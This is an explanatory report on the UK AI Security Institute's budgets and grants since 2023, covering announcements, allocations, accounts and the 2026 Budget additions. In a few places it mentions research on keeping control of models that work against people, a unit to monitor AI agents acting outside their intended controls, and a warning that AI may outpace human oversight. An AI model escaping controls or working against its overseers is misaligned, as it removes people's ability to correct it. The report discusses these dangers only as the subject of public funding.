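# UK AI Security Institute spending and grants since the Frontier AI Taskforce, compared with philanthropic AI safety funding

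## The institute, its history and how its money is counted

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government that studies the dangers of the most advanced AI systems. It began in April 2023 as a taskforce with an initial £100 million, and has since had four names and two parent departments. Its staff test AI models, often before their developers release them. They also research ways to make models safer, brief ministers and allied governments, and give grants to outside researchers.

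The AI Security Institute's website lists more than 100 technical staff and over £15 million for grants. Its research topics range from how much a model can help a hacker to how people could keep control of a model that works against them. A recent study featured on its home page compared the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of the closed models that leading companies keep on their own servers. The newest open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

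AISI cannot stop a company from releasing a model. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ruled out regulating companies, taking responsibility for release decisions or certifying systems as safe. The paper came from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent until July 2026. AISI gets access to unreleased models only if the companies agree. Its standing in government has still grown. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered AISI's expertise to AI companies and other countries. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

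### Four names in two years

Rishi Sunak's government announced the body in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are AI systems that are trained on huge amounts of data and can be adapted to many tasks. In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. He reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Ministers modelled the taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce of the Covid-19 pandemic, a unit with delegated authority to make decisions quickly.

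Ministers first wanted the Taskforce to build up British capability in foundation models and find uses for them in public services, as well as work on safety. On 7 September 2023 they renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce to acknowledge its work on evaluating risk. "Frontier" was the usual word for the most capable AI systems of the day. In a progress report published that day, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called itself "a start-up inside government".

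The technology secretary told a House of Lords committee that Sunak had announced the Taskforce's successor, the AI Safety Institute, on 26 October (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). It launched on 2 November, the last day of the international AI summit at Bletchley Park, and the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* presented it as a permanent footing for the Taskforce. Hogarth, the research team and the advisory board all moved to AISI, but DSIT kept two of the Taskforce's duties as its own policy work: finding public-sector uses of AI and strengthening British AI capability. This matters when tracing the money, because the first £100 million went to a Taskforce that had all of these duties.

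Peter Kyle, then technology secretary in the Labour government, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, its fourth name. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that AISI would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would leave bias and freedom of speech to other parts of his department. He also set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement of the same day, told Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always" had. The founding paper only partly supports this, because it included biased outputs, psychological harm and effects on democracy among the subjects of AISI's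 early tests. The change of name therefore did narrow the work, at least in its stated scope.

### A unit inside a department

AISI has never been a separate legal body. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute* entry in the online register of organisations lists it as a "sub organisation" of DSIT, and AISI's own website calls it a directorate, which in Whitehall means a division of a department. Before the upheaval of July 2026 it came under DSIT's director general for AI, whose other area, according to the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, was "AI opportunities". The Taskforce was also part of DSIT. According to the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, Donelan told MPs in September 2023 that a senior DSIT official oversaw the Taskforce's civil servants and reported to the department's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant,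 as Accounting Officer. The Accounting Officer answers to Parliament for how a department spends its money.

AISI publishes no accounts of its own because it is part of a government department and has no separate legal identity. Its salaries, contracts and grants go into the department's accounts with those of every other team there, and the department decides how much detail to give. By contrast, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, is a separate legal body and publishes an annual report and audited accounts that show what it paid its staff and what it gave away. AISI also has priority access to public supercomputers that a separate programme pays for, so some of what it uses is not in its budget. Its spending is public money and subject to audit, but outsiders have to piece it together from budget tables, ministers' answers to Parliament, contract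 notices and lists of awards.

AISI's parent department has also changed. On 21 July 2026 the new Burnham government announced that it would break up DSIT. Most of DSIT's science and innovation work went to an enlarged business department, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), and its digital and online safety work went to the culture department. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government, according to the UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. Within the Cabinet Office, AISI belongs to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, according to the government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*.

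The UK government's *AI Security Institute* page now lists AISI as part of the Cabinet Office, but AISI's own website is out of date. The foot of the page for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which AISI's two directors published on 30 November, still describes AISI as "within" DSIT. The new AI Taskforce, which Burnham set up in the Cabinet Office in July 2026 under Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientist, is a different body from the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023, although ministers again cited the Vaccine Taskforce as their inspiration. The new taskforce runs the government's overall AI strategy and the use of AI in public services.

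The Institute for Government, a think tank, disliked the move and judged that DSIT had been "a department that made sense". In the House of Lords, the engineer Lionel Tarassenko warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, which he equated with three generations of frontier models, and asked for assurances that AISI would keep its momentum. According to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, the minister confirmed that UKRI's £9.22 billion research budget would continue and that UKRI would move to BIST. AISI and UKRI, the largest public research funder, therefore now have different parent departments.

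The date of the move also complicates the accounts. *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* (Markson, 2026) reported that the changes were to take effect on 21 July "where possible", almost four months into the government's financial year. Budget documents from before the summer list AISI's money under DSIT, but anyone looking for it afterwards has to start with the Cabinet Office.

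### One sum, three figures

The UK government's financial year runs from 1 April to 31 March, so 2025–26 ends on 31 March 2026. A payment made in February 2026 falls in 2025–26, but a charity that keeps its records by calendar year would count it in 2026.

Public money also has different names when it is promised, planned and spent. Suppose that in March 2030 ministers promise £90 million over three years for an invented Flood Research Unit. The £90 million is an announcement, a sum that ministers name in public, often for several years together and sometimes for no stated period. Officials then plan to give the unit £20 million in its first year, £30 million in its second and £40 million in its third. Each of these yearly sums is an allocation. Recruitment goes slowly, and by the end of March 2031 the unit has spent only £14 million. That £14 million, which accountants record in the government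 department's accounts after the year ends, is the outturn.

| Financial year | Allocation | Outturn |
|---|---|---|
| 2030–31 | £20m | £14m |
| 2031–32 | £30m | £27m |
| 2032–33 | £40m | £37m |
| Three years together | £90m | £78m |

Adding the announcement, the first allocation and the first outturn gives £124 million, a sum that nobody promised. Comparing the £90 million with a charity's grants for a single year overstates the unit's first-year spending more than sixfold. The missing £12 million may not be available to the unit later, because a department can carry unspent money into the next year only within limits and with the Treasury's agreement.

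Real announcements are often vaguer than the invented one. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published days before the October Budget, includes "an additional £120 million investment" in AISI. It doesn't give the period this covers, although it lists an item on the future of jobs in the same package as £10 million per year. The £120 million would average £30 million a year if it were spread over four years. Five weeks later the Prime Minister's Office cited £500 million from the Budget for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, without giving AISI's share. The four items under the Treasury's AI security heading add up to £415 million. Neither total shows how much AISI will have to spend in a given year.

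Each allocation is also split into a resource budget for day-to-day costs, such as pay, rent and services, and a capital budget for investment, such as buildings and equipment. The Treasury sets both in a Spending Review, which fixes departments' budgets for several years ahead, and a department cannot freely turn capital into resource money. Treasury rules class most research and development as investment, whatever the money buys, so a scientist's salary can come out of the capital budget. The founding paper placed AISI's funding within the government's research and development spending. If £15 million of the Flood Research Unit's first £20 million were capital, a reader who looked only at the resource table would find £5 million, a quarter of the unit's funding.

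### Grants, contracts and help in kind

AISI can spend money on its own work or pass it on to others. A grant supports a project that belongs to the recipient. For example, a university team proposes a study, receives the money and publishes what it finds. A contract buys something for AISI. If AISI hires a company to write test questions about dangerous biology, AISI specifies the questions and uses them. Only grants count as external funding, although the same university may receive both kinds of payment. Contracts count as in-house spending, along with staff and computing, because they pay for work that AISI has chosen to do.

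Suppose the Flood Research Unit spent £8 million of its £14 million on staff and computers, £4 million on contracts and £2 million on grants. In-house spending is then £12 million, and grants are 14 per cent of the total. The unit's press office has also published an accurate list of new awards worth £6 million, to be paid over three years, with only the first £2 million due in 2030–31. Dividing the £6 million by the year's outturn would give a grant share of 43 per cent, three times the true share. Grant-makers commonly publish the full value of an award when they make it, so charities' databases can lead to the same error as governments' award lists.

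In-kind support is help other than cash: computing time, access to a model, or the hours of the funder's own staff. If another ministry lends the flood researchers £3 million worth of time on its supercomputer, the unit is better off but its outturn is still £14 million. AISI receives a lot of in-kind support, through the public supercomputers and the companies that let it test models before release. In a larger example from a neighbouring field, the October 2026 package includes up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new AI Biosecurity Lab to use their models, twice the £100 million in cash that the government is putting in. The companies set the prices at which those credits count, and the credits may cost them much less to provide than their face value. It is therefore safer to list in-kind support beside cash than to add the two together.

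### The philanthropic funders

Before 2023, research on the safety of advanced AI depended heavily on a few private donors. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Another is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, backed mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Several of these funders have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with their resources. When Hogarth took over the Taskforce, he said AI safety had "until now" been under-resourced. £100 million from a single government looked very large beside what the donors were giving. People have compared government and private funding ever since, partly because the same researchers can apply for both, and partly because donors deciding where to give want to know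 how much of the field the state now pays for.

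## Announcements of 2023: the first £100 million

The UK government announced the £100 million on 24 April 2023, six months before AISI existed. Its press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, described the money as "initial start-up funding" for a taskforce that did not yet have a chair. "Initial" implied that more would follow, but the government did not say how much, or over what period it would spend the £100 million.

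The Taskforce's £100 million was separate from the roughly £900 million that the March 2023 Budget had set aside for computing. The computing money was for an "exascale" supercomputer, which can do a billion billion calculations a second, and for the AI Research Resource, a group of public machines for AI researchers. The Taskforce was to help steer this money towards foundation models but would not hold it. In its second progress report, of 30 October 2023, the Taskforce said it had helped DSIT and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer on which its researchers would run larger experiments. The computing programme paid for Isambard-AI because it was part of the AI Research Resource, which the UK government valued at £300 million when it launched AISI.

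### From national capability to testing models

In April the government planned to spend the £100 million on "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement". Ministers hoped that buying AI for public services would create openings for British firms. They wanted "sovereign" capabilities, which Britain would control itself, and expected the first pilots in public services within six months. Their examples were quicker diagnoses in hospitals and more time for teachers to teach. Safety was part of the plan, largely because people would not adopt a technology they did not trust. A month later the junior minister Paul Scully still described the Taskforce to MPs as "responsible for accelerating the UK's capability" (Scully (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer).

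On 7 June Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. On 18 June the UK government named Hogarth as chair, with the same "initial £100 million" in funding, and made safety research "a key focus" for the months before the summit. On 12 September Hogarth told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that his "core objective is state capacity", meaning the government's own ability to understand and judge the technology. He said he had been told to build a research team quickly (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He argued that private companies now led the field and that the state could not let them judge the safety of their own systems.

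The Taskforce kept its older purpose for a while. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer of 28 September, Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, gave it two missions, to help the public and private sectors use foundation models safely and to evaluate risks at the frontier (Camrose, 2023). He added that it was not competing with the companies to build frontier models. The £100 million would not have paid for many of them. At the September hearing, Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a British AI company, said that training and developing a single model, OpenAI's GPT-4, cost something like $100 million.

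When AISI launched on 2 November, testing new models became its first function, and the older duties stayed in DSIT. The same House of Lords committee concluded in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) that the government's attention was shifting "too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". Its witnesses had warned that people learn many of the skills needed for safety work by building commercial models, so a country that neglected its AI industry would also end up with less safety expertise. The government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, replied that the work was still balanced and only the rhetoric had changed, while Camrose conceded that the emphasis had shifted.

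The £100 million seems to have moved to AISI along with the safety work. The committee's report treats the whole sum as AISI's, with nothing held back for the duties that stayed in DSIT. Neither of the Taskforce's 2023 progress reports mentions a public-service pilot, although the six months that ministers had allowed for the first ones ended in late October. No minister published a breakdown by purpose, so some of the money may still have gone to such work before November.

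### Two financial years

On 28 November 2023 Baroness Harding, a member of the Lords committee, asked Camrose how much of its budget AISI had spent so far that year. She thought the budget was £100 million a year. According to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for that day, Camrose gave no spending figure. He thought the budget was "about £65 million a year for the remainder of the decade", or £400 million in total, and offered a fuller breakdown in writing.

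The £100 million covered 2023–24 and 2024–25, according to the House of Lords report, which drew on Camrose's *Letter to the Chair from Viscount Camrose* (2024). The letter is dated 8 December 2023, and the committee published it a month later. The report puts the 2023–24 budget at £35.5 million, which leaves £64.5 million for 2024–25 and matches Camrose's "about £65 million".

Harding had also asked how the money was split between people and computing. The committee's report instead divides the 2023–24 budget by accounting class, with 86.6 per cent as capital (about £30.7 million) and 13.4 per cent as resource (about £4.8 million). Camrose told the committee that the money "goes principally on people", which is unlikely if all the salaries came out of the £4.8 million. DSIT probably counted researchers' pay as capital, so the split doesn't answer Harding's question.

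### The promise for the rest of the decade

In AISI's launch paper, DSIT committed the government to "a continuation of the Taskforce's 2024 to 2025 funding as an annual amount" until the end of the decade, provided that AISI demonstrated "the continued requirement for that level of public funds". DSIT did not put a figure on the 2024–25 funding, and Donelan named no sum in her letter to the Lords committee on the same day. The public learned the amount only when Camrose answered Harding nearly four weeks later.

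| Financial years | Sum | Status at the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | £35.5m | Budget for the year |
| 2024–25 | about £64.5m | Remainder of the £100m |
| 2025–26 to 2029–30 | about £64.5m a year, or £320m in all | Promised, on a condition |
| All seven years | about £420m | "£400 million" in ministers' round figure |

The £400 million includes the first £100 million, so adding the two counts the first two years twice. The new money promised in November 2023 was a little over £300 million, and all of it depended on the condition. Camrose told the committee that AISI would have to show "ongoing value added", whereas DSIT's launch paper required it to show that it still needed the money. An institute doing valuable work that had become cheaper could pass Camrose's test and fail DSIT's. Neither version specifies who would judge, or when.

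The promise was also for a level sum, with no adjustment for inflation. If prices rose 2 per cent a year, £64.5 million in 2029–30 would buy roughly a tenth less than in 2024–25. A bigger weakness was that the Spending Review then in force ended in March 2025, so DSIT had no settled budget for any of the five later years. A general election was also due by January 2025. The November promise was therefore a statement of intent, and later governments would have to find the money in their own budgets.

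### What was spent by March 2024 and March 2025

The public statements of 2023 and early 2024 do not establish how much of the £100 million the Taskforce and AISI had spent by March 2024. The two progress reports that the Frontier AI Taskforce published in 2023 contain no spending figures. In the second, Hogarth measured progress by the research team's combined experience in frontier AI, which had grown from 3 years in June to 50 in early September and 150 by the end of October.

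He also listed 11 partner organisations, including the testing group ARC Evals (since renamed METR), the research institute RAND and the security firm Trail of Bits, but did not give the value of any agreement. He wrote that hiring was the hardest part because pay for machine-learning researchers had risen sharply: "We can't compete on compensation". The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024) counted more than 30 technical researchers.

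If 30 researchers had worked for all of 2023–24 at £200,000 each, including pension and employer's taxes, they would have cost £6 million, about a sixth of the £35.5 million budget. The real figure was probably lower, because the team was smaller for most of that year. The rest of the budget had to cover the Taskforce's other civil servants, computing, secure premises and payments to partners, unless some of it went unspent. These statements don't show how much went on each or how much was unspent.

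The 2023 announcements do not show that any of the £100 million went on grants. The House of Lords report quotes the government's description of the planned spending, mostly on safety research, as "a mix of staffing costs, infrastructure and contractual arrangements". Contracts with partners would fall under the last of these. The list does not include grants to outside researchers, and no minister set aside part of the money for them in 2023.

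There is even less evidence of spending by March 2025, because the 2023 statements could only give a plan, under which AISI would have had the full £100 million to spend by then. On 7 March 2024, the UK government's *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower* (2024) referred to "the £100 million already invested to establish the UK's AI Safety Institute". "Invested" must have meant something closer to "committed", because the first financial year still had three weeks left and its budget was £35.5 million. The Taskforce and AISI could have spent the whole £100 million by then only by spending almost three times that budget. If DSIT kept to its plans, total spending was at most £35.5 million by March 2024 and £100 million by March 2025, and only the department's accounts could show how far below those limits it fell.

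### How far an announcement can be trusted

The April 2023 announcement is good evidence that the British government was willing to put £100 million into a new body for frontier AI. The sum also turned out to be a real budget, since eight months later the government could divide it between two named financial years.

The stated purpose of the £100 million changed during 2023, though the sum did not. The April press release presented it mainly as money for industrial policy and public services, while the November launch paper presented it mainly as safety funding. In that paper, DSIT cited the £100 million as proof that Britain was providing more money for AI safety than any other country. That may well have been true, but ministers had first announced the money for other purposes as well, and a fair ranking would need every country's figure for the same years and the same kind of work.

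The £100 million figure was a worse guide to the yearly rate. Harding took it for one year's budget, though a minister was there to correct her. *The AI Safety Institute Network*, a comparison of national institutes by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, lists the UK's funding as "100 million GBP, funding secured until 2030". This combines the two-year sum with the promise for the decade. Spread over the seven financial years to March 2030, £100 million would be about £14 million a year, less than a quarter of the rate Camrose described. The funding was also conditional, so it was not secure. The UK Parliament's web page *AI large language models have started a global discussion about the future* (2024), which presented the £400 million as a key figure when the Lords report came out, also omits the condition.

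The £35.5 million budget for 2023–24 is therefore the best starting point for comparing 2023 government funding with a charity's grants for a single year. However, it is planned spending, most of it on the government's own staff, equipment and contracts.

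## Budget documents: annual allocations from 2024–25 to 2029–30

DSIT has listed AISI by name in its published research budgets since April 2025, so there is a planned figure for every year from 2025–26. DSIT gave AISI £66 million for 2025–26 and planned £60 million for each of the next four years. In October 2026 the Treasury added £120 million without saying which years it covers. The table shows two ways of spreading that money across the years, and the funding level that the Sunak government promised in November 2023.

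| Financial year | Allocation before October 2026 | With £120m spread over three years | With £120m spread over four years | Level promised in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | about £64.5m | about £64.5m | about £64.5m | – |
| 2025–26 | £66m | £66m | £66m | £64.5m |
| 2026–27 | £60m | £60m | £90m | £64.5m |
| 2027–28 | £60m | £100m | £90m | £64.5m |
| 2028–29 | £60m | £100m | £90m | £64.5m |
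| 2029–30 | £60m | £100m | £90m | £64.5m |
| Total, 2025–26 to 2029–30 | £306m | £426m | £426m | £322.5m |

The 2024–25 figure of £64.5 million is the least reliable in the table because it is the remainder of the first £100 million. If DSIT carried unspent money forward from 2023–24, AISI had more than that available in 2024–25, though the two-year total would still be £100 million.

The £66 million for 2025–26 is a firmer figure. DSIT (2025) fairly called it "continued investment" in allocations published on 4 April 2025, since it was £1.5 million more than the previous year's sum. In its first full financial year, the Labour government kept AISI's funding at roughly the level its predecessor had planned. AISI received less than 0.5% of DSIT's £13.9 billion research budget, while the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, received £184 million. Funding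 for the public supercomputers that AISI uses was in UKRI's budget.

### The £240 million of the 2025 Spending Review

In June 2025 Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, set departments' budgets for the following years. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, DSIT received £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for developing British AI and spreading its use. The £2 billion included £240 million for AISI and up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to support British AI companies, and it also had to fund a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource.

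It was unclear at first how many years the £240 million covered, because the Spending Review set resource budgets for three years and capital budgets for four. Over three years it would have been £80 million a year, a fifth more than AISI had in 2025–26, while over four it would have been £60 million a year, a cut. On 30 October 2025, DSIT (2025) confirmed the four-year period in a table of research plans to 2029–30, which showed £60 million for AISI in each year.

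The fall from £66 million to £60 million is a 9 per cent cut in cash terms. Inflation would deepen the cut in real terms, because the allocation then stays at £60 million. If prices rose by 2 per cent a year, the Bank of England's target, £60 million in 2029–30 would buy what £55.4 million bought in 2025–26, 16 per cent less than AISI had that year. At 3 per cent inflation, the real-terms cut would be 19 per cent. General inflation may understate the cut, because AISI's main cost is probably specialist staff, whose pay Hogarth described in 2023 as rising sharply.

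DSIT said its total research budget would grow in real terms. Of the nine lines in its table, only AISI and the British contribution to European Union programmes were lower in 2029–30 than in 2025–26. DSIT attributed the European reduction to the winding down of a guarantee scheme and an automatic correction to Britain's payments. Over the same period, UKRI's budget was to rise by 13 per cent and ARIA's was to more than double.

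DSIT commented on AISI's figures only in a footnote, where it explained that the funding reflected planned activity "to maintain current operations" over the Spending Review period. A smaller budget can pay for the same operations if the £66 million included one-off costs, or if help in kind, possibly from the larger public supercomputers, replaces something AISI used to buy. Otherwise AISI would have had to do a little less each year, or do the same work more cheaply. The footnote does at least show that in 2025 the government had no plan for AISI to grow before 2030.

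### How firm the yearly figures are

DSIT warned that its figures were "a guide" and might not match actual spending. It planned to move money between years when projects ran late, reuse money from programmes that underspent, and reduce funding for disappointing work. AISI could therefore gain or lose money. If it recruited more slowly than planned, for instance, DSIT could give the unspent money to another programme.

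The same table shows that spending plans can change considerably within a year. In October 2025 DSIT planned to spend £2,736 million on European Union programmes in 2025–26, but it cut this to £2,028 million when it revised its budget late in that financial year, according to a document on the UK Parliament website. ARIA's allocation hardly changed.

No similar check is possible for AISI. None of the 13 headings in the revised capital budget for 2025–26 is AISI, and the capital budget for 2026–27 has no AISI heading either. DSIT (2026) set out the 2026–27 budget in May in a memorandum on its Main Estimate, the yearly request for Parliament's approval to spend. AISI's £60 million is probably part of the £1,207 million under "Other costs". DSIT added that allocations might change during the year as ministers found new uses for underspends. Parliament therefore approves AISI's money as a small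 part of much larger sums, and a minister could raise or lower it without a separate vote.

The memorandum also lists several lines from the research plans as capital spending, at exactly the same values, including ARIA's £220 million and the European programmes' £2,121 million. The Spending Review did not set any resource budgets for 2029–30, so AISI's £60 million for that year must be capital. If the earlier years follow the same pattern, any resource budget for AISI's day-to-day costs comes on top of the £60 million. That budget may be small, since it was about £4.8 million in 2023–24.

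### The extra £120 million

On 24 October 2026 HM Treasury announced the additional £120 million for AISI to test new AI systems, carry out research and develop technical standards. The new chancellor, John Healey, included it in his Budget four days later (Koopman, 2026, *Budget 2026*). The money seems to be new, because DSIT reported in May that the Treasury had provided no additional funding since the 2025 settlement. Added to the existing £240 million, it would bring the total to £360 million for the four years from April 2026, if AISI receives all of the new money by March 2030.

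The Treasury's release and Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) both itemise the package, but neither divides the £120 million by year. If the Treasury has published a yearly breakdown, it would be in the Budget's policy tables or in a minister's later answer to Parliament, and it would replace the two estimates in the table above.

The three-year estimate is the more likely of the two. The three years would run from April 2027, the start of the first full financial year after the Budget, to the end of the existing capital budgets. The package also included £23 million for an AI Economics Institute "over three years", according to The Next Web's *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (2026). On the three-year estimate, AISI would have £100 million a year from 2027–28, 52 per cent more than in 2025–26.

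The four-year estimate gives AISI £90 million a year, starting in 2026–27. Almost seven months of that year had gone by Budget day, so AISI would have had five months to spend an extra £30 million, or £6 million a month on top of its existing £5 million. It could do that by buying a large block of computing time, but not by hiring researchers. The Treasury could also make a smaller first payment in 2026–27 or increase the funding gradually. If it phased the extra money as £20 million, £40 million and £60 million over the three years from 2027–28, AISI's allocation would rise from £80 million to £120 million, with the same average of £100 million.

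Part of the increase only makes up for the earlier cut. At 2 per cent inflation, AISI would have needed about £277 million over the four years to March 2030 to keep the buying power of £66 million a year. Before the increase, it had £240 million. About £37 million of the new money therefore restores AISI's 2025–26 buying power, and about £83 million pays for growth. At 3 per cent inflation, restoring that buying power would take £44 million.

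AISI's budget for 2028–29 or 2029–30 could also change as a result of the coming ten-year plan or the "next spending review", both mentioned in HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026). DSIT planned the £60 million a year, but AISI now belongs to the Cabinet Office. Budgets normally follow a unit that moves between departments, but the Cabinet Office will decide how much detail to publish and whether to move money within the year.

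### Security money beside AISI's

The Treasury announced AISI's £120 million in a list of security projects, and Healey added two more projects on Budget day. Most of the money in the list is for work other than AISI's.

| Item | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120m | Testing AI systems, research and technical standards |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | £100m for a laboratory to detect biological threats; £65m for surveillance and medical countermeasures |
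| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | Finding cyber weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | AI agents for cyber defence, including a £25m challenge fund for British companies |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Monitoring AI agents that act outside their intended controls, and responding to incidents |
| Cyber security in public services | £24m | Hospitals, schools and local authorities |
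| Total | £479m | |

The Prime Minister's Office probably rounded up this £479 million total when it cited £500 million in November. A quarter of the total is new money for AISI.

The Treasury's release does not put AISI in charge of any of the other projects. It names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research as helping the biosecurity laboratory, but not AISI, although AISI studies biological misuse of AI. The obvious partner for the cyber work is the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber attacks. It is to open an AI centre in Manchester, which The Next Web reported will train government specialists. The table omits the money for that expansion because Reuters described it as "an unspecified sum".

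The £40 million National Agentic Security Unit is the hardest item to assign to a budget. The unit is meant to detect and respond to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as running software or sending messages, when they go out of control. AISI already researches how people could keep control of such systems, so it could plausibly host the unit or supply its methods. But AISI mainly tests models and publishes research, whereas an incident unit would need to monitor systems in use in businesses and public services and act quickly when one went wrong. Koopman described the unit as new and did not name a parent body. If ministers put it inside AISI, the £360 million for the four years to March 2030 would become £400 million. Until they announce that, the £40 million is best left out of AISI's budget.

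### The directors' letter of November 2026

A month after the Budget, AISI's directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a letter that points to a heavier workload. Burnham read two passages from the letter, dated 29 November 2026, to a committee of MPs the next day. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, an article by one of those MPs (Byrne, 2026), includes the transcript. In those passages, the directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, which was speeding up development. They also wrote that AI might, on its current course, advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they called this highly uncertain.

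Neither passage mentions money or staff, but they make a budget designed "to maintain current operations" look out of date, since the same number of testers would face more capable models arriving more often. The £120 million may close that gap, but the Treasury set that amount before the directors wrote these passages.

Burnham's proposals could add to AISI's work. He told the MPs that independent experts should check whether developers were managing risks effectively, and that these experts might be "embedded within the AI labs". He did not say who would employ them or how much this would cost. If AISI took on the job, it would need people in several companies at once, in addition to the staff who now test models.

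### The allocations against the 2023 promise

Funding at the level DSIT promised in November 2023 would have given AISI £322.5 million over the five years from 2025–26. Before the October 2026 addition, DSIT had allocated £306 million for those years, which was £16.5 million, or 5 per cent, less. The allocation was £1.5 million above the promised level in the first year and £4.5 million below it in each of the other four.

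The allocations for the seven years from 2023–24 add up to £406 million, which meets Camrose's version of the promise, a round £400 million, despite a change of government and a Spending Review. They do not meet DSIT's more exact commitment to a level annual sum. The department could have relied on its condition and argued that AISI no longer needed £64.5 million a year, but it mentioned neither the condition nor the promise in its October 2025 plans.

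With all of the new £120 million, AISI's allocations for the five years reach £426 million, about a third more than the Sunak government promised in 2023. If the Treasury spread the money over five years to 2031–32, the last year of its Budget forecast, £72 million would arrive by March 2030 and the total would be £378 million, still more than the 2023 promise. On existing plans, AISI would need at least £16.5 million of the new money by March 2030 to match that promise.

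## Accounts, staffing and contracts: what was spent in-house

AISI probably spent most of the £66 million that DSIT allocated to it for 2025–26, and roughly £25 million of that went on staff. Contracts with outside companies may have cost another £13 million. These are estimates from headcounts, payment lists and a few contract notices, because DSIT's annual accounts combine AISI's spending with that of much larger programmes.

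### AISI in the department's accounts

Each summer DSIT publishes accounts for the financial year that ended in March. In the accounts for 2025–26, DSIT (2026) divided its spending since 2021–22 among 12 areas, including UKRI, the Met Office and the Government Digital Service. AISI is not listed separately in any year.

| Financial year | AISI's allocation | DSIT's total spending | Allocation as a share of the total |
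|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | £35.5m | £13,375m | 0.27% |
| 2024–25 | about £64.5m | £14,239m | 0.45% |
| 2025–26 | £66m | £15,506m | 0.43% |

AISI's money is probably in one of three broad areas: "Other science and research" (£441 million in 2025–26), "Digital, broadcasting, media and broadband" (£243 million) or "Other" (£600 million). "Other" more than doubled in a single year, and the increase was five times AISI's whole allocation. If AISI is in that line, the total would have risen sharply even if AISI had spent nothing. DSIT took these figures from internal reports and warned that they do not match its audited statement directly.

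DSIT's audited statement shows that its capital spending in 2025–26, which probably includes nearly all of AISI's spending, was £132 million below the budget Parliament approved. DSIT explained about £104 million of the gap, including £43 million at UKRI and £21.3 million in its AI Group, which contained AISI. It attributed the AI Group's underspend to a supercomputer project. If AISI had spent far less than its budget, DSIT would probably have said so.

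That leaves about £28 million of the capital underspend unexplained. If all of it were AISI's, the institute would have spent £38 million, but this is very unlikely because many other teams share the same budget. The true figure is probably much closer to £66 million. However, DSIT measured the underspend against its final budget for the year. If officials had moved money from AISI to another programme in the autumn, AISI would have spent less than £66 million without any underspend in the accounts. Officials could also have moved money to AISI, although no extra money seems to have come from the Treasury. The late additions to DSIT's 2025–26 budget, listed in a memorandum on the UK Parliament website, were for the satellite company Eutelsat and for depreciation.

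There is less evidence for 2024–25. The National Audit Office (2025) reported that DSIT spent £735.5 million less than its budget that year. That is 11 times AISI's allocation, so the total would be similar whether AISI spent all of its money or very little. AISI is more likely to have underspent than in 2025–26, because it had just over 30 technical researchers at the start of the year and had to recruit quickly.

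DSIT's *Response* (2024), a reply to a freedom of information request, puts the department's spending on the Bletchley Park summit in 2023–24 at £27.7 million. This is more than three-quarters of the Taskforce's £35.5 million budget for the same year, but most of it must have come from elsewhere, because only about £4.8 million of that budget was for day-to-day costs and a conference would normally count as one. Adding the summit to the Taskforce's budget would give about £63 million, which is a fair measure of what the government set aside for AI safety that year but overstates what the Taskforce had to spend.

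DSIT does not always answer such requests in full. In September 2024 someone asked for AISI's budget for a San Francisco conference that November and the criteria for choosing guests. The department released only part of this information in a second DSIT *Response*.

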